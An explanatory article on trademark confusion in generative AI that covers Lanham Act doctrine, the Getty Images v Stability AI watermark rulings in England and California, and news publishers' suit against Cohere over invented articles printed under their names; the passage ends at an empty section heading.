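# Consumer Confusion and Impersonation in AI Outputs and Model Identities

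## What trademark law means by confusion

In trademark law, consumer confusion is a buyer's mistaken belief about which business made, sponsored or approved a product. The rules against it are meant to ensure that people who choose a familiar name get goods from the company behind that name, and that the company keeps the customers its reputation has earned.

Generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, can confuse consumers in several new ways. An image generator can reproduce a stock-photo agency's logo in a picture the agency never owned. A chatbot can print an invented article under a real newspaper's name, imitate a living author, or give a competitor's name when a user asks what it is. A company can sell access to one AI system while telling customers they are getting another. In the United States, the main law for such cases is the Lanham Act, the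 federal trademark statute of 1946.

A few technical terms come up throughout:

- A model is the program, trained on large amounts of data, that does the generating.
- A prompt is the text or other input that a user gives to a model.
- An output is whatever the model returns.
- A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the company running a service adds ahead of the user's prompt, usually out of the user's sight.
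- An API (application programming interface) is a channel through which one company's software can send prompts to another company's model and get outputs back, usually for a fee.
- An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set in training, so that others can download it and run it themselves.
- A hallucination is content that a model invents and presents as fact.

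### Marks, and the two sections that protect them

A mark is a word, logo or other sign that shows buyers which business a product comes from. Section 45 of the Lanham Act, as compiled by the US Patent and Trademark Office, USPTO (2013), defines a trademark as a sign that identifies one seller's goods, distinguishes them from other people's, and indicates their source "even if that source is unknown". A shopper need not know which corporation owns a brand of soap, as long as she can rely on the same name meaning the same source. The Act uses the term "service mark" for the equivalent sign on a service, such as banking or a chatbot subscription. The look of a product or its packaging can also indicate its source, and lawyers call this trade dress.

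Section 32 makes a person liable for using a copy or imitation of a registered mark in commerce, without the owner's consent, to sell or advertise something when that use is likely to confuse or deceive. A second clause covers anyone who copies a registered mark onto labels, packaging or advertisements meant for commercial use. Under that clause, the owner can recover profits or damages only if the copier knew the copy was meant to deceive.

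One New York case hints that judges may apply this second clause even when software prints a logo without any person deciding to print it. *United States Annual Review* (Davis and Welch, 2026), a yearly survey of US trademark decisions, describes the case, which six publishers brought against Google over advertisements for allegedly pirated books. Google argued that it had merely accepted the advertisers' photographs through an automated process. The judge let the claim go ahead, remarking among other things that Google had cited no case exempting automated processes. That early ruling decided only whether the suit could proceed, so it carries limited weight.

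Section 43(a) does not require a registered trademark. As worded in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, section 43(a)(1)(A) covers confusion about a person's "affiliation, connection, or association" with someone else, or about the "origin, sponsorship, or approval" of goods and services. Section 43(a)(1)(B) covers advertising that misrepresents the "nature, characteristics, qualities, or geographic origin" of the advertiser's own product or a rival's. A mattress maker that sews a competitor's label onto its mattresses risks liability under (A), while one that advertises polyester as wool risks liability under (B), even if it uses its own label.

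False advertising under (B) has its own five-part test. The defendant must have made a false or misleading statement of fact about a product. The statement must have deceived, or been capable of deceiving, a substantial part of the potential customers, and it must matter to their decision to buy. The product must be in interstate commerce, and the plaintiff must have suffered harm or be likely to. Boasting does not count as a statement of fact. In a dispute between the software companies Oracle and Rimini Street, the federal appeals court for the western states (the Ninth Circuit) threw out liability for general claims about whose security was better. It upheld liability for a claim to offer "holistic" security, because that phrase has a settled meaning in the industry and the product did not meet it. The statement must also circulate widely enough to be advertising, so a few private remarks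 do not qualify.

The deceived buyer is usually not the one who sues. Section 32 of the Lanham Act gives the right to sue to the mark's registered owner. For false advertising, the Supreme Court held in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014) that a plaintiff needs an injury to its own sales or commercial reputation, which a disappointed customer does not have.

### The elements of a claim

Infringement of a registered mark under section 32 and false designation of origin under section 43(a)(1)(A) share one test. A federal judge in New York, McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, set it out in a suit that news publishers brought against the AI company Cohere. The plaintiff must show that:

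1. it owns a valid mark;
2. the defendant used that mark in commerce without consent;
3. the use is likely to confuse consumers about the origin or sponsorship of the defendant's goods.

A trademark's validity depends mostly on how well it singles out one seller. "Apple" does this very well for computers and not at all for fruit. A merely descriptive name gets protection only once the public connects it with a particular business.

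Outsiders tend to overlook the element of use in commerce. Under section 45, a mark is used in commerce for goods when it appears on the product, its container, its tags or the display around it, and the goods are sold or shipped. For services, the mark must be used in selling or advertising a service that the defendant actually provides. McMahon applied a shorter version, asking whether the defendant displayed the mark to consumers in connection with a commercial transaction. The requirement excludes some claims. One man registered his own name as a mark for financial services, lost a child-support case, and then sued the judge and the clerk for printing the name in court papers. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, affirmed the dismissal of his suit because nobody had used the name in commerce. Activity outside profit-making business can still meet the requirement.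 Davis and Welch also describe a ruling against breakaway members of a state Libertarian Party who kept soliciting donations under the national party's name. The court held that the Act applied because the name identified to donors who was soliciting the money.

### How a court decides that confusion is likely

The third element takes up most of the argument. A plaintiff need not prove that anyone has made a mistake yet. The test is whether an appreciable number of ordinary buyers probably would. Surveys are one common way of showing it, and each federal appeals court also has a list of factors for judges to weigh. The Second Circuit's list comes from a 1961 case between Polaroid and an electronics company called Polarad:

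1. the strength of the plaintiff's mark;
2. the similarity of the two marks;
3. how close the products are to each other in the market;
4. the likelihood that the plaintiff will "bridge the gap" and move into the defendant's line of business;
5. actual confusion, if there has been any;
6. the defendant's good or bad faith in choosing its mark;
7. the quality of the defendant's product;
8. the sophistication of the buyers.

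The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore much of the AI industry, uses a list from a 1979 case about Sleekcraft boats. Seven of its eight factors are in substance the same as *Polaroid*'s. The eighth is the marketing channels the two parties use, which takes the place of *Polaroid*'s factor on the quality of the defendant's product. Lists used elsewhere have six to ten factors.

Courts weigh these factors rather than simply counting them, as a recent case about Big Boy restaurants in Ohio illustrates. Two companies held rights to the same name in different territories, and one moved to open restaurants in the other's. The judge found that the name had been strong there for decades, that the two businesses sold similar food under an identical mark to the same customers through the same channels, and that people choose this kind of restaurant without much care. The newcomer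 evidently meant to profit from the name's local history. There was no evidence that any diner had been confused, but the judge gave this little weight because the restaurants had not yet opened. Other courts call actual confusion the best evidence there is. Both views make sense, because proof of real mistakes is strong evidence, but a lack of such proof is informative only if buyers have had a fair chance to make them.

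McMahon observed that the factors suit a comparison between two distinct but similar marks, and that a court need not work through them when the defendant has used an identical one. Many AI cases involve an allegedly identical mark, because the complaint is that the model reproduced the plaintiff's own name or logo.

British courts judge likely confusion through the "global assessment" that the Court of Justice of the European Union set out in *Sabel v Puma* (1997) and later cases. The judge imagines an average consumer of the goods who is reasonably well informed, observant and careful, but who rarely sees the two marks side by side and has to rely on an imperfect memory. The judge then weighs together how similar the marks are in look, sound and meaning, how distinctive the earlier mark is, and how similar the goods are. A strong resemblance between the marks can make up for a weaker one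 between the goods, and vice versa. The average consumer has to think that the goods come from the same business or from economically linked businesses; being reminded of the earlier mark is not enough. Where both the sign and the goods are identical to the owner's, the owner does not have to prove confusion under UK or EU law.

### What buyers are mistaken about, and when

Section 43(a)(1)(A) covers confusion about source, sponsorship and affiliation. Source is the simplest case, as when a buyer wrongly thinks Nike made a shoe. A buyer is confused about sponsorship if they know another firm printed a T-shirt but wrongly think the team on the front approved it. A motorist is confused about affiliation if they think an independent garage belongs to the carmaker's network. A false suggestion that a person or company approves of a product or is connected with it is also called false endorsement.

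The scope of sponsorship confusion is disputed. In a recent Pennsylvania case, a clothing seller used Penn State's imagery without permission and argued that people wear such clothes to show an attachment to the university and do not care who made or licensed them. The judge thought the seller had "just barely" produced enough evidence to support this defence, and refused to rule for the university without a trial. If the seller is right, a logo that people want for its own sake may not indicate to them who made or licensed the product.

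The mistake also has to concern someone's goods or services. A doctor sued the board that had revoked his certification because its website still displayed his name, next to notices of the revocation. His false-association claim failed on appeal because nothing in it suggested that patients would misunderstand where his services, or anyone else's, came from.

Confusion can arise at different moments. In the standard case, the buyer is mistaken at the time of purchase. Initial-interest confusion comes earlier and is cleared up before the purchase, and courts disagree about how much it should count. Post-sale confusion affects people other than the buyer. In a 1955 case about copies of an expensive Swiss clock, the Second Circuit accepted that buyers might know they were getting a copy, but saw harm in visitors to their homes mistaking it for the prestigious original. This reasoning would also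 cover a person who generates a picture and, knowing it is synthetic, passes it on with a news agency's logo in the corner.

### Dilution, passing off and reverse passing off

Dilution is harm to a famous mark's distinctiveness or reputation, and it requires no confusion. If a company started selling Rolex garden hoses, nobody would think that the watchmaker had gone into gardening, but the name would gradually stop referring only to the watchmaker. This is blurring under the statute. Tarnishment, the other kind of dilution, is an association that damages the famous mark's reputation. Dilution law protects only marks that the general public of the United States widely recognises, which excludes most businesses. Courts usually order the user to stop, and they can award money only for wilful conduct. News reporting, noncommercial use and comparative advertising are exempt, as is parody, unless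 the parodist uses the mark as its own brand.

Justia's *Jack Daniel's™ Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023) summarises a Supreme Court case in which the distiller alleged both infringement and dilution over a dog toy that imitated its whiskey bottle. The toy's label replaced "Jack Daniel's" with "Bad Spaniels" and turned the rest of the text into a joke about a dog and a carpet. After the Supreme Court sent the case back, a trial judge in Arizona found in January 2025 that buyers were unlikely to be confused, but that the toy tarnished the whiskey brand.

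Passing off is presenting one's own product as someone else's. A bar does this when a customer orders Coca-Cola and the bartender serves a cheaper cola without saying so. Reverse passing off is presenting someone else's product as one's own, as when a bakery buys supermarket cakes and sells them in its own boxes.

Passing off can violate trademark law even if customers don't mind or notice. In a Florida case, the defendants had told buyers that the plaintiffs made printed circuit boards that came from another factory. The defendants pointed out that no customer had complained, but the judge called the customers' views "somewhat irrelevant" because the victim of passing off may be the company whose name the seller used. To prove reverse passing off, in which a seller presents someone else's product as its own, a plaintiff has to show that the item was originally the plaintiff's, that the defendant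 misrepresented its origin, that confusion was likely and that harm followed. A lyricist in Georgia failed on the first elements. He had recorded a catchphrase that other people later used in new songs, but by his own account they had made those songs themselves, so they were not selling his product as theirs.

### What this law leaves unprotected

Trademark law protects signs that identify the source of goods or services, which leaves out much of what authors and artists value. Anyone may use an idea, and painting in another artist's style generally does not infringe a trademark. However, some artists suing AI companies have claimed their styles as trade dress, and a California court declined to dismiss that claim in 2024.

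Trademark law does not protect credit as such, either. In *Dastar* (2003), as FindLaw summarises it, the Supreme Court held that section 43(a) does not prevent "the unaccredited copying of an uncopyrighted work". A false claim to credit can still break the law if it misleads people about the product itself. In 2009 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases, rejected a challenge to a company that had wrongly called its product "innovative", because it saw the complaint as really being about authorship. In 2024 it allowed a claim against a shoe company that had falsely advertised a feature as patented, because the advertising tied the supposed patent to tangible benefits that buyers would expect from the shoe.

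Copyright is a separate right, and infringing it doesn't require confusing anyone. It protects original expression, and the owner has to show that the defendant copied it closely enough for an ordinary observer to see the borrowing. A pirated novel with the right author's name on the cover infringes copyright even though every reader knows who wrote it. An invented article under a newspaper's name may take only the name, without copying any sentence the paper has published.

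## Generated images that carry another company's watermark

Image generators raise the same problem as invented articles, because they can put a photo agency's name on a scene that copies none of the agency's photographs. Stock-photo agencies print a visible watermark, a name or logo, across the previews on their websites. It discourages people from using a picture without paying and shows them whom to pay. Someone who finds this mark on a synthetic image has some reason to think the agency made the image or agreed to it.

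Getty Images, one of the largest picture agencies, has sued Stability AI in England and California over generated images that carry its watermarks. Getty sells pictures under two names, Getty Images and iStock, each with its own watermark. Stability AI launched the image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022. Only the English case has gone to trial. The High Court decided it in November 2025 in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Smith, 2025).

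### Why a model draws a watermark

Stable Diffusion starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise in steps, with the prompt guiding each step, until a picture remains. The weights that control these steps are trained on an enormous collection of captioned pictures from the internet. The model stores statistical patterns from these pictures, such as what usually appears in a picture whose caption contains a given word, rather than copies of them.

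If thousands of training images carry the same logo in the same place, the model learns the logo as a pattern. Engineers call this memorisation, and it mostly comes from repetition. When one photograph appears hundreds of times in the training data, the model may learn to reproduce the whole photograph. The technical experts, Professor Farid for Getty and Professor Brox for Stability, cited an earlier experiment by Carlini and colleagues, which found memorised images that had between 200 and 3,000 duplicates. To learn the watermark alone, a model probably needs to see the same logo on many different pictures with different captions, but neither expert could say how many.

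Some prompt words produced watermarked pictures more often than others, and some prompts hardly ever produce them. "Vector art", digital illustration built from lines and shapes, tended to bring out the iStock mark, and "news photo" the Getty Images mark. One user who wanted a drawing of the northern lights complained of getting only night photographs with Getty watermarks. Users can also type a negative prompt, a list of things to leave out. On Reddit, one user said that putting "watermark" there usually worked, but another still got watermarks.

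Versions of Stable Diffusion differ because their developers trained them on different data. There is no sign that anyone filtered watermarked pictures out of the data for v1.1. From v1.2, the developers removed pictures that their software rated more than 50% likely to carry a watermark, but some remained. Stability trained v2.0 and v2.1 from scratch on filtered data, and watermarks still appeared in the output. During development of the later SD XL, staff treated watermarks as a reason not to launch. One employee wrote that an early build was producing a watermark "every other generation", and an attempted fix seems to have filled the pictures with random furniture.

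Stability's later models rarely produced watermarks in testing. Getty's team tried 2,600 times to generate one with the released SD XL and the later v1.6, using prompts designed for the purpose, but never succeeded. Separate tests produced one watermark from SD XL and three from v1.6. Smith inferred that Stability had by then filtered its training data properly. This suggests that the earlier watermarks were avoidable, which is relevant to who should be held responsible for them.

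### Whether anyone in Britain had seen one

By the end of the trial, Getty had abandoned its claims that Stability infringed copyright by training the model or through its outputs. One narrower copyright claim remained, along with the trademark claims. For each version of the model, Getty had to prove that at least one watermark of each kind had appeared on an image generated in the United Kingdom. One was enough because Stability had not formally argued that the problem was too trivial to matter, though it did argue that Getty could not prove even one.

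Getty had 26 watermarked images that people had generated in ordinary use, but no evidence that any of those people were in Britain. It also had results from tests run for the lawsuit. Many of the test prompts were captions copied from Getty's website, including one of more than sixty words about a White House welcome for the French president. Others were captions that ChatGPT had reworded, or invented captions in Getty's style, such as one describing a fictional footballer celebrating a win over Arsenal on a stated date.

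Stability called these prompts contrived, and Smith agreed. The woman who chose them for Getty accepted that she had only wanted to make the model produce watermarks. The tests showed that it could, which Stability admitted, but they helped Getty only if real users wrote such prompts. As evidence that they did, Getty turned to its own AI image generator, where 690 of 470,000 prompts matched one of Getty's captions in five words or more. A random sample of 10,000 prompts from Stable Diffusion's users contained one match, "a flower in the middle of the desert", a phrase anybody might write. Getty's witness conceded that the users of the two generators behave differently.

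Smith accepted the evidence about the two short phrases, "vector art" and "news photo". In August 2022 a Reddit user asked for "vector art" of a factory with carbon-capture equipment and got an image with the iStock watermark. Someone using v1.5, a version outside the case, included "news photo" in a prompt for Donald Trump behind bars and got the Getty Images watermark. Smith thought it reasonable to infer that people in Britain had typed the same phrases, and nobody suggested that the model works differently in different countries. She found it more likely than not that British users of v1.2, v1.3 and v1.4 had seen both watermarks, and that users of v2.0 and v2.1 had seen the Getty Images one.

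Stability had run its own test, putting 1,000 prompts from real users through four model versions and generating 4,000 images with each. None of the images had a watermark. Both experts thought the sample was too small to establish how common watermarks are, and probably skewed towards artists. The result was also hard to reconcile with Stability's admission that watermarks had appeared to a "non-trivial extent" in the v1 models worldwide.

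Smith found no evidence that any ordinary user had ever generated a watermarked image with Stable Diffusion XL or v1.6. Getty's staff and lawyers had searched Reddit, Twitter and Discord, where people had complained about the older versions, so she gave weight to the absence of complaints about the newer ones.

### Who uses the mark, the developer or the person typing

A defendant infringes a trademark only by using it, and Stability argued that its customers were the ones using the marks. The argument had respectable support in decisions of the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court had held that Google does not itself use a trademark when an advertiser buys it as a search keyword, because Google only supplies the technical means. It reached similar conclusions about eBay, when sellers listed infringing goods on its site, and about Amazon, when it stored perfume for a seller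 without knowing that the sale was unlawful. Under these cases, using a sign requires active behaviour and direct or indirect control over the act. Stability likewise supplies a tool, which produces no image until someone types a prompt.

Smith thought the comparison left out too much. Stability's barrister first told her that users were completely in control, then accepted that this was an overstatement. Users choose the words, but not the training data or the filters. Farid said that with Stable Diffusion, "at some point I push a button and I lose control", whereas in Photoshop the user places every pixel.

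Stability also hurt its own case by insisting that nobody wants a watermark, since it spoils the picture. If so, users can hardly be deciding when one appears. Stability had chosen the training data for its v2 models and could have removed the watermarked pictures. On its own platforms, it also checked outputs and blocked some as harmful. Smith concluded that only Stability had control over the watermarks "in any meaningful sense of the word". She applied this even to people who had downloaded a v2 model and ran it on their own computers, although Stability controls less of what happens there.

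However, Stability was not liable for every copy of its model. CompVis, a university research group in Munich, had published v1 on its own pages, and Smith found that Stability was not responsible for that release, although it had paid for computing power, helped with development and publicised the launch. She therefore counted v1 outputs only if they came through Stability's API or, for v1.4, through its website DreamStudio. By one estimate, Stability's official channels had produced under 5.5% of all images made with Stable Diffusion and its offshoots. Under this reasoning, a company that helps build an open-weight model is liable for the marks in its outputs only if it also made that model available itself.

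### What users take the watermark to mean

Stability argued that even if it was using the sign, nobody would take the sign to show where the picture came from. Whether that was right depended on the average consumer, and Smith identified three kinds: people who download the model, who are technically skilled; people who use the API, who know a good deal, though less; and DreamStudio's customers, who need no special skill. She thought all of them would pay at least moderate attention to the pictures, since they had asked for them in their own words.

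Stability argued that such people would recognise the watermark as a leftover from training. DreamStudio carries Stability's name throughout, and a real partnership with Getty would appear in ordinary branding, not as a misspelt logo above a garbled photographer's name. Consumers also know that agencies use watermarks to prevent unpaid use, so it would be strange for a partner to print one on a finished picture. A logo within a picture may also not indicate the picture's source. Getty's website shows a photograph of an Intel sign, and visitors don't conclude that they are dealing with Intel.

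Smith accepted that the two technically skilled groups would not believe that Getty had supplied the picture. But people can know that a model was trained on Getty's photographs without knowing whether Getty agreed to it. She found that a significant proportion of these users would think that Stability had a licence, and a mistaken belief in such a link counts as confusion. Some DreamStudio customers would think that the picture itself came from Getty. In her view, the purpose of watermarks did not help Stability either, because an unsophisticated user might take one as a warning that Getty held rights in the image.

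There was little evidence of actual confusion. The best evidence was a message that an American customer sent to Getty in October 2022. One prompt was putting iStock watermarks on well over half of the customer's images, and the customer asked whether they were legal to use and how Stable Diffusion licensed material from Getty. Getty replied that it had no connection with the service. The customer wrote back, "I kind of assumed as much", and asked Getty to explain the images. Stability took this reply to mean that the customer had never been misled. Smith thought that writing in to ask about licensing was enough to show confusion. Either reading is possible, and nobody could ask the customer because Getty had redacted the names of the people who contacted it.

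The Reddit posts are harder to use. Most of the posters knew why the watermark was there, which supported Stability. Smith relied on the posts because they connected Stable Diffusion with Getty's pictures, and only some of the posters seemed to think that Getty had not consented. One post she counted as a response to the brand came from a user who was "not sure istock will approve those generated pictures", which sounds at least as much like someone who assumed there was no licence.

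The finding of confusion therefore rests largely on the judge's own assessment, supported by one ambiguous message and no consumer survey. British law allows judges to rely on common sense for ordinary goods and services, and a lack of complaints rarely decides the matter. Smith also had a plausible explanation for the lack of complaints: people who get a spoiled picture throw it away and generate another.

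Getty also asked the court to consider a fourth group, the friends and colleagues who see a generated picture later. The UK Supreme Court had confirmed in 2025 that post-sale confusion counts. Smith rejected this group as unrealistic, because people share the pictures that turned out well. The only users known to have shared watermarked pictures did so to point out how odd the watermarks were.

The Supreme Court's ruling helped Getty on a different point. Smith said that customers can take a watermark as a sign of origin when it appears on the screen, even though they have already signed up. Stability had argued that a trademark serves this purpose only before a purchase.

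### The extra "i"

Getty made its trademark claims under three parts of section 10 of the Trade Marks Act 1994. Section 10(1) covers identical signs used for identical goods or services, and the owner does not have to prove confusion. Courts ignore a difference between the signs only if it is so slight that the average consumer might not notice it. In an earlier case, a judge disregarded the hyphen in "Web-Sphere".

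The parties compared the marks on four sample pictures. In two of them, one of spaceships and one of a dream, the iStock name was clear enough that Smith called it identical. The best Getty Images watermark from an ordinary user was on a picture of a Japanese temple garden, made with v2.1, and it appeared to read "imaiges". Getty said the extra letter was a shadow. Smith looked at the picture on her screen and found the "i" no fainter than the letters beside it. She held that the mark was not identical because the extra letter changed both the look and the sound of the word.

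A closer match appeared on a picture of Barack Obama, where the watermark differed from the registered name only by an apostrophe and a missing space. Smith said she would have accepted it as identical, but the picture was generated from one of the copied captions she had already ruled out as unrepresentative. After she circulated her draft judgment, Getty asked her to look at 17 more pictures from the "news photo" tests. She refused because Getty had made no arguments about those pictures at trial.

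Stability also denied that the goods and services were identical, arguing that Getty had registered its marks years before software could generate images from text. Smith agreed that a synthetic image is not a photograph, but held that registrations for "digital imaging services" and "downloadable digital illustrations and graphics" were broad enough to cover a new way of making the same sort of thing. The registration for "digital imaging services" did not extend to people who ran the model on their own computers.

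Section 10(2) covers signs that are only similar to the mark, as long as confusion is likely. Here the extra letter mattered much less, because to someone relying on memory "imaiges" in the familiar grey banner looks very much like the original. Section 10(3) protects well-known marks against harm to their distinctiveness or reputation and against free riding, whether or not anyone is confused. It is the closest British counterpart to American dilution law, and Smith dismissed that claim. Her other findings were:

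| Version | iStock watermark | Getty Images watermark |
|---|---|---|
| v1 models, through Stability's API or (v1.4) DreamStudio | Infringement under 10(1) and 10(2) | No infringement found |
| v2.1 | No evidence that a user ever got one | Infringement under 10(2) |
| SD XL and v1.6 | No evidence that a user ever got one | No evidence that a user ever got one |

She tied the infringements to particular pictures because the model's watermarks vary, from clear marks to what she called a "splodge". The more distorted the mark or the odder the picture, the more likely a viewer is to think the mark appeared by accident. A ruling about one output therefore does not settle whether another infringes.

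Smith also said it was impossible to know on what scale clear watermarks had appeared. The tests showed that they could occur, but not how often. The more than 243 million images that DreamStudio's customers had made, which Stability held, might have been better evidence. Stability's lawyers said transferring them would take 472 hours and storing them would be very expensive, and Getty did not press for them.

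The ruling has little practical effect because, by December 2025, Stability had retired all the versions concerned and given the court an undertaking about its future conduct. That month Smith (2025), in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, refused Stability permission to appeal against the trademark findings. She thought Stability was mostly trying to reargue the facts, and that its reading of the October 2022 message showed only that another judge might have interpreted the message differently.

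She did let Getty appeal on its remaining copyright claim, which depends on whether a model can itself be an "infringing copy" of the works used to train it. Getty took that question to the Court of Appeal in 2026. *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, a commentary by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes Getty's aim as a finding of copyright infringement. The appeal does not cover the trademark findings.

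### The California case

Getty first sued Stability in the United States in February 2023, in Delaware, and later brought its case in federal court in Northern California. It alleges that Stability trained its models on more than 12 million Getty pictures. Stability asked the court to dismiss several of the claims before either side presented evidence. On such a motion, a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they support a plausible claim.

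On April 23, 2026, Judge Trina Thompson allowed Getty's claims against Stability for infringement, false designation of origin and dilution to proceed, according to Fraser and Freire (2026) in *Northern District of California Allows Trademark Claims Against AI To Proceed*. Stability's argument that an accidental watermark is not a use in commerce did not persuade her at this stage, but she did not settle the question. Getty had cited McMahon's decision in the Cohere case, which treated showing a mark even to non-paying users as use in commerce.

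On confusion, Stability's main argument was that the marks were distorted. According to Getty Images (2026), Stability described the watermarks in an April 6 court filing as "limited one-off instances" on low-quality or grotesque pictures. Getty replied that they were pervasive and appeared on attractive pictures too. Thompson could not resolve that dispute without evidence and had only to decide whether Getty's version was plausible. She thought it reasonable to assume that consumers who saw the distorted mark "might be confused to some extent". Getty faced a much stricter test in London, where Smith examined the letters one by one.

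The two sides also disagree about why the watermarks appear, although the experts in London agreed on the cause. In California, Getty's lawyers say that overfitting may explain why the model sometimes reproduces a whole Getty photograph, but that they don't yet know why it puts Getty's name on new pictures. They have a legal reason to distinguish the two, because their false-designation claim covers only images that do not resemble any Getty photograph. That limit helped the claim avoid being barred by the Supreme Court's decision in *Dastar*.

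The dilution claim needed facts suggesting that Getty's mark is a household name. Getty alleged 2.8 billion searches a year on its website and more than 708,000 customers in over 200 countries, and said that its pictures appear daily in the world's leading newspapers and magazines. It did not say how many people recognise the name. Thompson noticed this omission but found that the allegations together made fame plausible. Getty will need stronger evidence at trial, because customer and search numbers show that its business is large but not that the general public knows its name.

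Thompson dismissed a related claim that Stability had supplied false copyright information by printing the watermark. Getty had adequately alleged that Stability knew about the watermarks, but not that it intended to bring about or hide copyright infringement, which the statute also requires. Getty may try to plead the claim again.

The order therefore leaves open how many watermarks American users saw, whether those users were misled, and whether a developer counts as using a mark that its model adds unprompted. The trademark claims now go to discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and data. If Stability still has the DreamStudio images, Getty could request them and find out how often the watermarks appeared.

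## Invented articles printed under a publisher's name

When a user asks for a particular newspaper article, a chatbot may write one itself and put the newspaper's name on it, much as Stable Diffusion put Getty's watermark on images it generated. Chatbots tend to spell the name correctly, which avoids disputes over whether a garbled version matches the publisher's name.

### Why a model makes up an article

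Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, sets out how one publisher suing OpenAI describes the training of language models, the kind behind chatbots. The developer splits a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, hides some of them, and trains the model to predict the hidden ones. Eventually the model can write text that reads like a person's. It memorises some passages and can repeat them word for word, but from most articles it keeps only general patterns, such as how local news reports are worded or which names tend to come up in stories about Fort Worth.

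A user who requests a specific article is therefore usually asking for something the model doesn't have, but the model can still continue the text plausibly. After the words "Here is the article from the Fort Worth Star-Telegram", a plausible continuation is a headline and a few paragraphs of local news, and nothing in the process checks whether the paper ever ran the story.

Command, a model made by the Canadian AI company Cohere, actually produced that opening line and followed it with an article full of invented details. *Memo of Law in Opp. to Motion to Dismiss* (Zebrak, Pariser, Chen et al., 2025) quotes the line on behalf of fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, the Guardian and the Los Angeles Times, that are suing Cohere in New York.

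Many services reduce the problem with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches the web or a database and adds the documents it finds to the prompt, so the model can work from the actual article. Command's users can switch this feature on or off. With it on, the publishers say, Command reproduces their articles, sometimes almost in full, and they are suing over that under copyright law. With it off, Command "will often hallucinate an answer", though nobody outside Cohere knows how often. The trademark claims concern these hallucinations.

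### Cohere's arguments and the judge's answers

On November 13, 2025, McMahon refused Cohere's request to dismiss the trademark claims before either side had gathered evidence. She had to assume the publishers' allegations were true, so her order is a better guide to what the law covers than to what Command did.

Cohere said that it had not used the publishers' names in commerce, because its customers pay for access to an API regardless of what the model writes, and each output goes to a single user. On this view, a newspaper's name in an output doesn't help sell anything. McMahon pointed to the free trial on Cohere's website, which is meant to attract paying customers. A visitor who gets a fake article there sees the newspaper's name while Cohere is advertising its service. McMahon also accepted that fake articles could reduce the publishers' traffic and subscriptions, because people who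 trust the answer have less reason to visit the paper's site.

Cohere cited a 2005 Second Circuit decision about software that opened pop-up advertisements when people visited a competitor's website. McMahon found the case unhelpful because that software never displayed the competitor's mark. Cohere also said that what its model can do depends on each customer's private installation. She replied that using a mark inside a company's internal software can still infringe.

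Even so, her reasoning fits the free trial better than it fits a bank that runs Command on its own computers under a negotiated contract, because nobody is advertising to the bank's staff. The publishers respond that customers pay for the model because of its answers, and that a respected newspaper's name makes an answer look more reliable. McMahon did not have to decide whether that would be enough by itself.

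Cohere also objected that the publishers hadn't shown "use of their marks in the real world with a real person". The publishers' examples came from their own investigators. McMahon held that an investigator's experience is enough to start a case, partly because outsiders cannot see what other people type into a chatbot. Smith, ruling after a trial, disregarded Getty's contrived prompts, and the publishers may eventually face the question of whether theirs were contrived too. Asking for an article by its title is more natural than pasting in a sixty-word photo caption, but Cohere can reply that someone who really wanted the article would have left retrieval on.

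Cohere argued that the publishers had not alleged any actual confusion or shown that the *Polaroid* factors pointed towards it. McMahon thought they didn't need to, because Cohere did not dispute that the names in its outputs were indistinguishable from the registered marks. The factors are meant for marks that differ somewhat, and New York courts generally treat counterfeit marks as inherently confusing.

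She still found confusion plausible. The publishers' names are well known, and Cohere promotes Command as a way to get news, so it competes with them for readers. Several publishers also license their work to other AI companies. OpenAI, for instance, has a deal to show articles from Business Insider and Politico in ChatGPT. A reader who knows about such deals could reasonably assume that Cohere has one too.

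The shortcut for identical marks comes from cases about counterfeit goods, and it doesn't fit chatbots perfectly. A fake Chanel handbag carries only Chanel's name, whereas Command's free trial runs on Cohere's own website, with Cohere's name on the page. A jury might think this difference matters, but it probably matters less than Cohere would like, because people often use chatbots to fetch other people's writing, and they can't tell from Cohere's name that the writing below it is fake.

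Cohere's last defence was nominative fair use, which lets a business use someone else's mark to refer to the mark owner's own product, as when a second-hand shop advertises genuine Chanel bags. The business may use the name only as far as it needs to, and must not suggest that the owner approves. Cohere said that it had merely repeated the newspaper's name to identify what the user had asked for, and that getting the article wrong did not change the nature of the use. The publishers replied that by this logic anybody could put Chanel's name on any handbag, as long as they meant it as identification, and McMahon agreed.

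Zebrak and colleagues also described an answer that would have qualified as nominative fair use. Command could have responded that it did not have access to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram article the user had requested. That answer would have used the newspaper's name to refer to its real article.

McMahon doubted that the defence applied but did not rule it out. How much Cohere used the names and whether a meaningful number of readers were misled must also wait for evidence. The two sides have since been exchanging documents, and a magistrate judge ordered the publishers to hand over their rules on using AI in their own newsrooms, according to Law360's *News Orgs Must Give Cohere AI Use Policies*.

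### Dastar and the two kinds of passing off

Cohere also argued that trademark law should not apply to "communicative products" such as text. Courts take this idea seriously because of *Dastar*, the 2003 Supreme Court decision on copying without credit.

*Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp* concerned a television series based on *Crusade in Europe*, Dwight Eisenhower's account of the Second World War. According to the Supreme Court's syllabus, Dastar copied nearly the whole series, retitled it and sold it as its own for much less than the authorised video set. Fox and its partners sued for reverse passing off, and the lower courts agreed with them.

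Scalia's (2003) opinion for the Court in *Dastar Corp. v. Twentieth Century Fox Film Corp* depended on what the Lanham Act means by the "origin" of goods. Scalia took it to mean whoever made the physical product, and Dastar had made its own videos. A wider reading would have undermined copyright law. Copyright is a bargain in which the author gets exclusive rights for a limited time, after which anyone may use the work without naming the author. If trademark law still required credit after that time, the author would keep some control over the work forever.

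This reasoning doesn't apply when a newspaper's name appears on an article it never published. The newspaper wants its name removed, not credit for the article, and removing it doesn't take away anyone's right to copy. McMahon therefore read *Dastar* as barring only claims of reverse passing off based on copied content. She called the publishers' complaint "a classic passing-off claim", since Cohere was allegedly presenting its own text as theirs.

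*Dastar* would matter more if a chatbot made the opposite mistake and presented a publisher's work as its own. If Command did this with a rewritten Guardian investigation, the Guardian might have a copyright claim where the wording was close enough, but it probably could not use trademark law to get its name added.

### The karaoke objection

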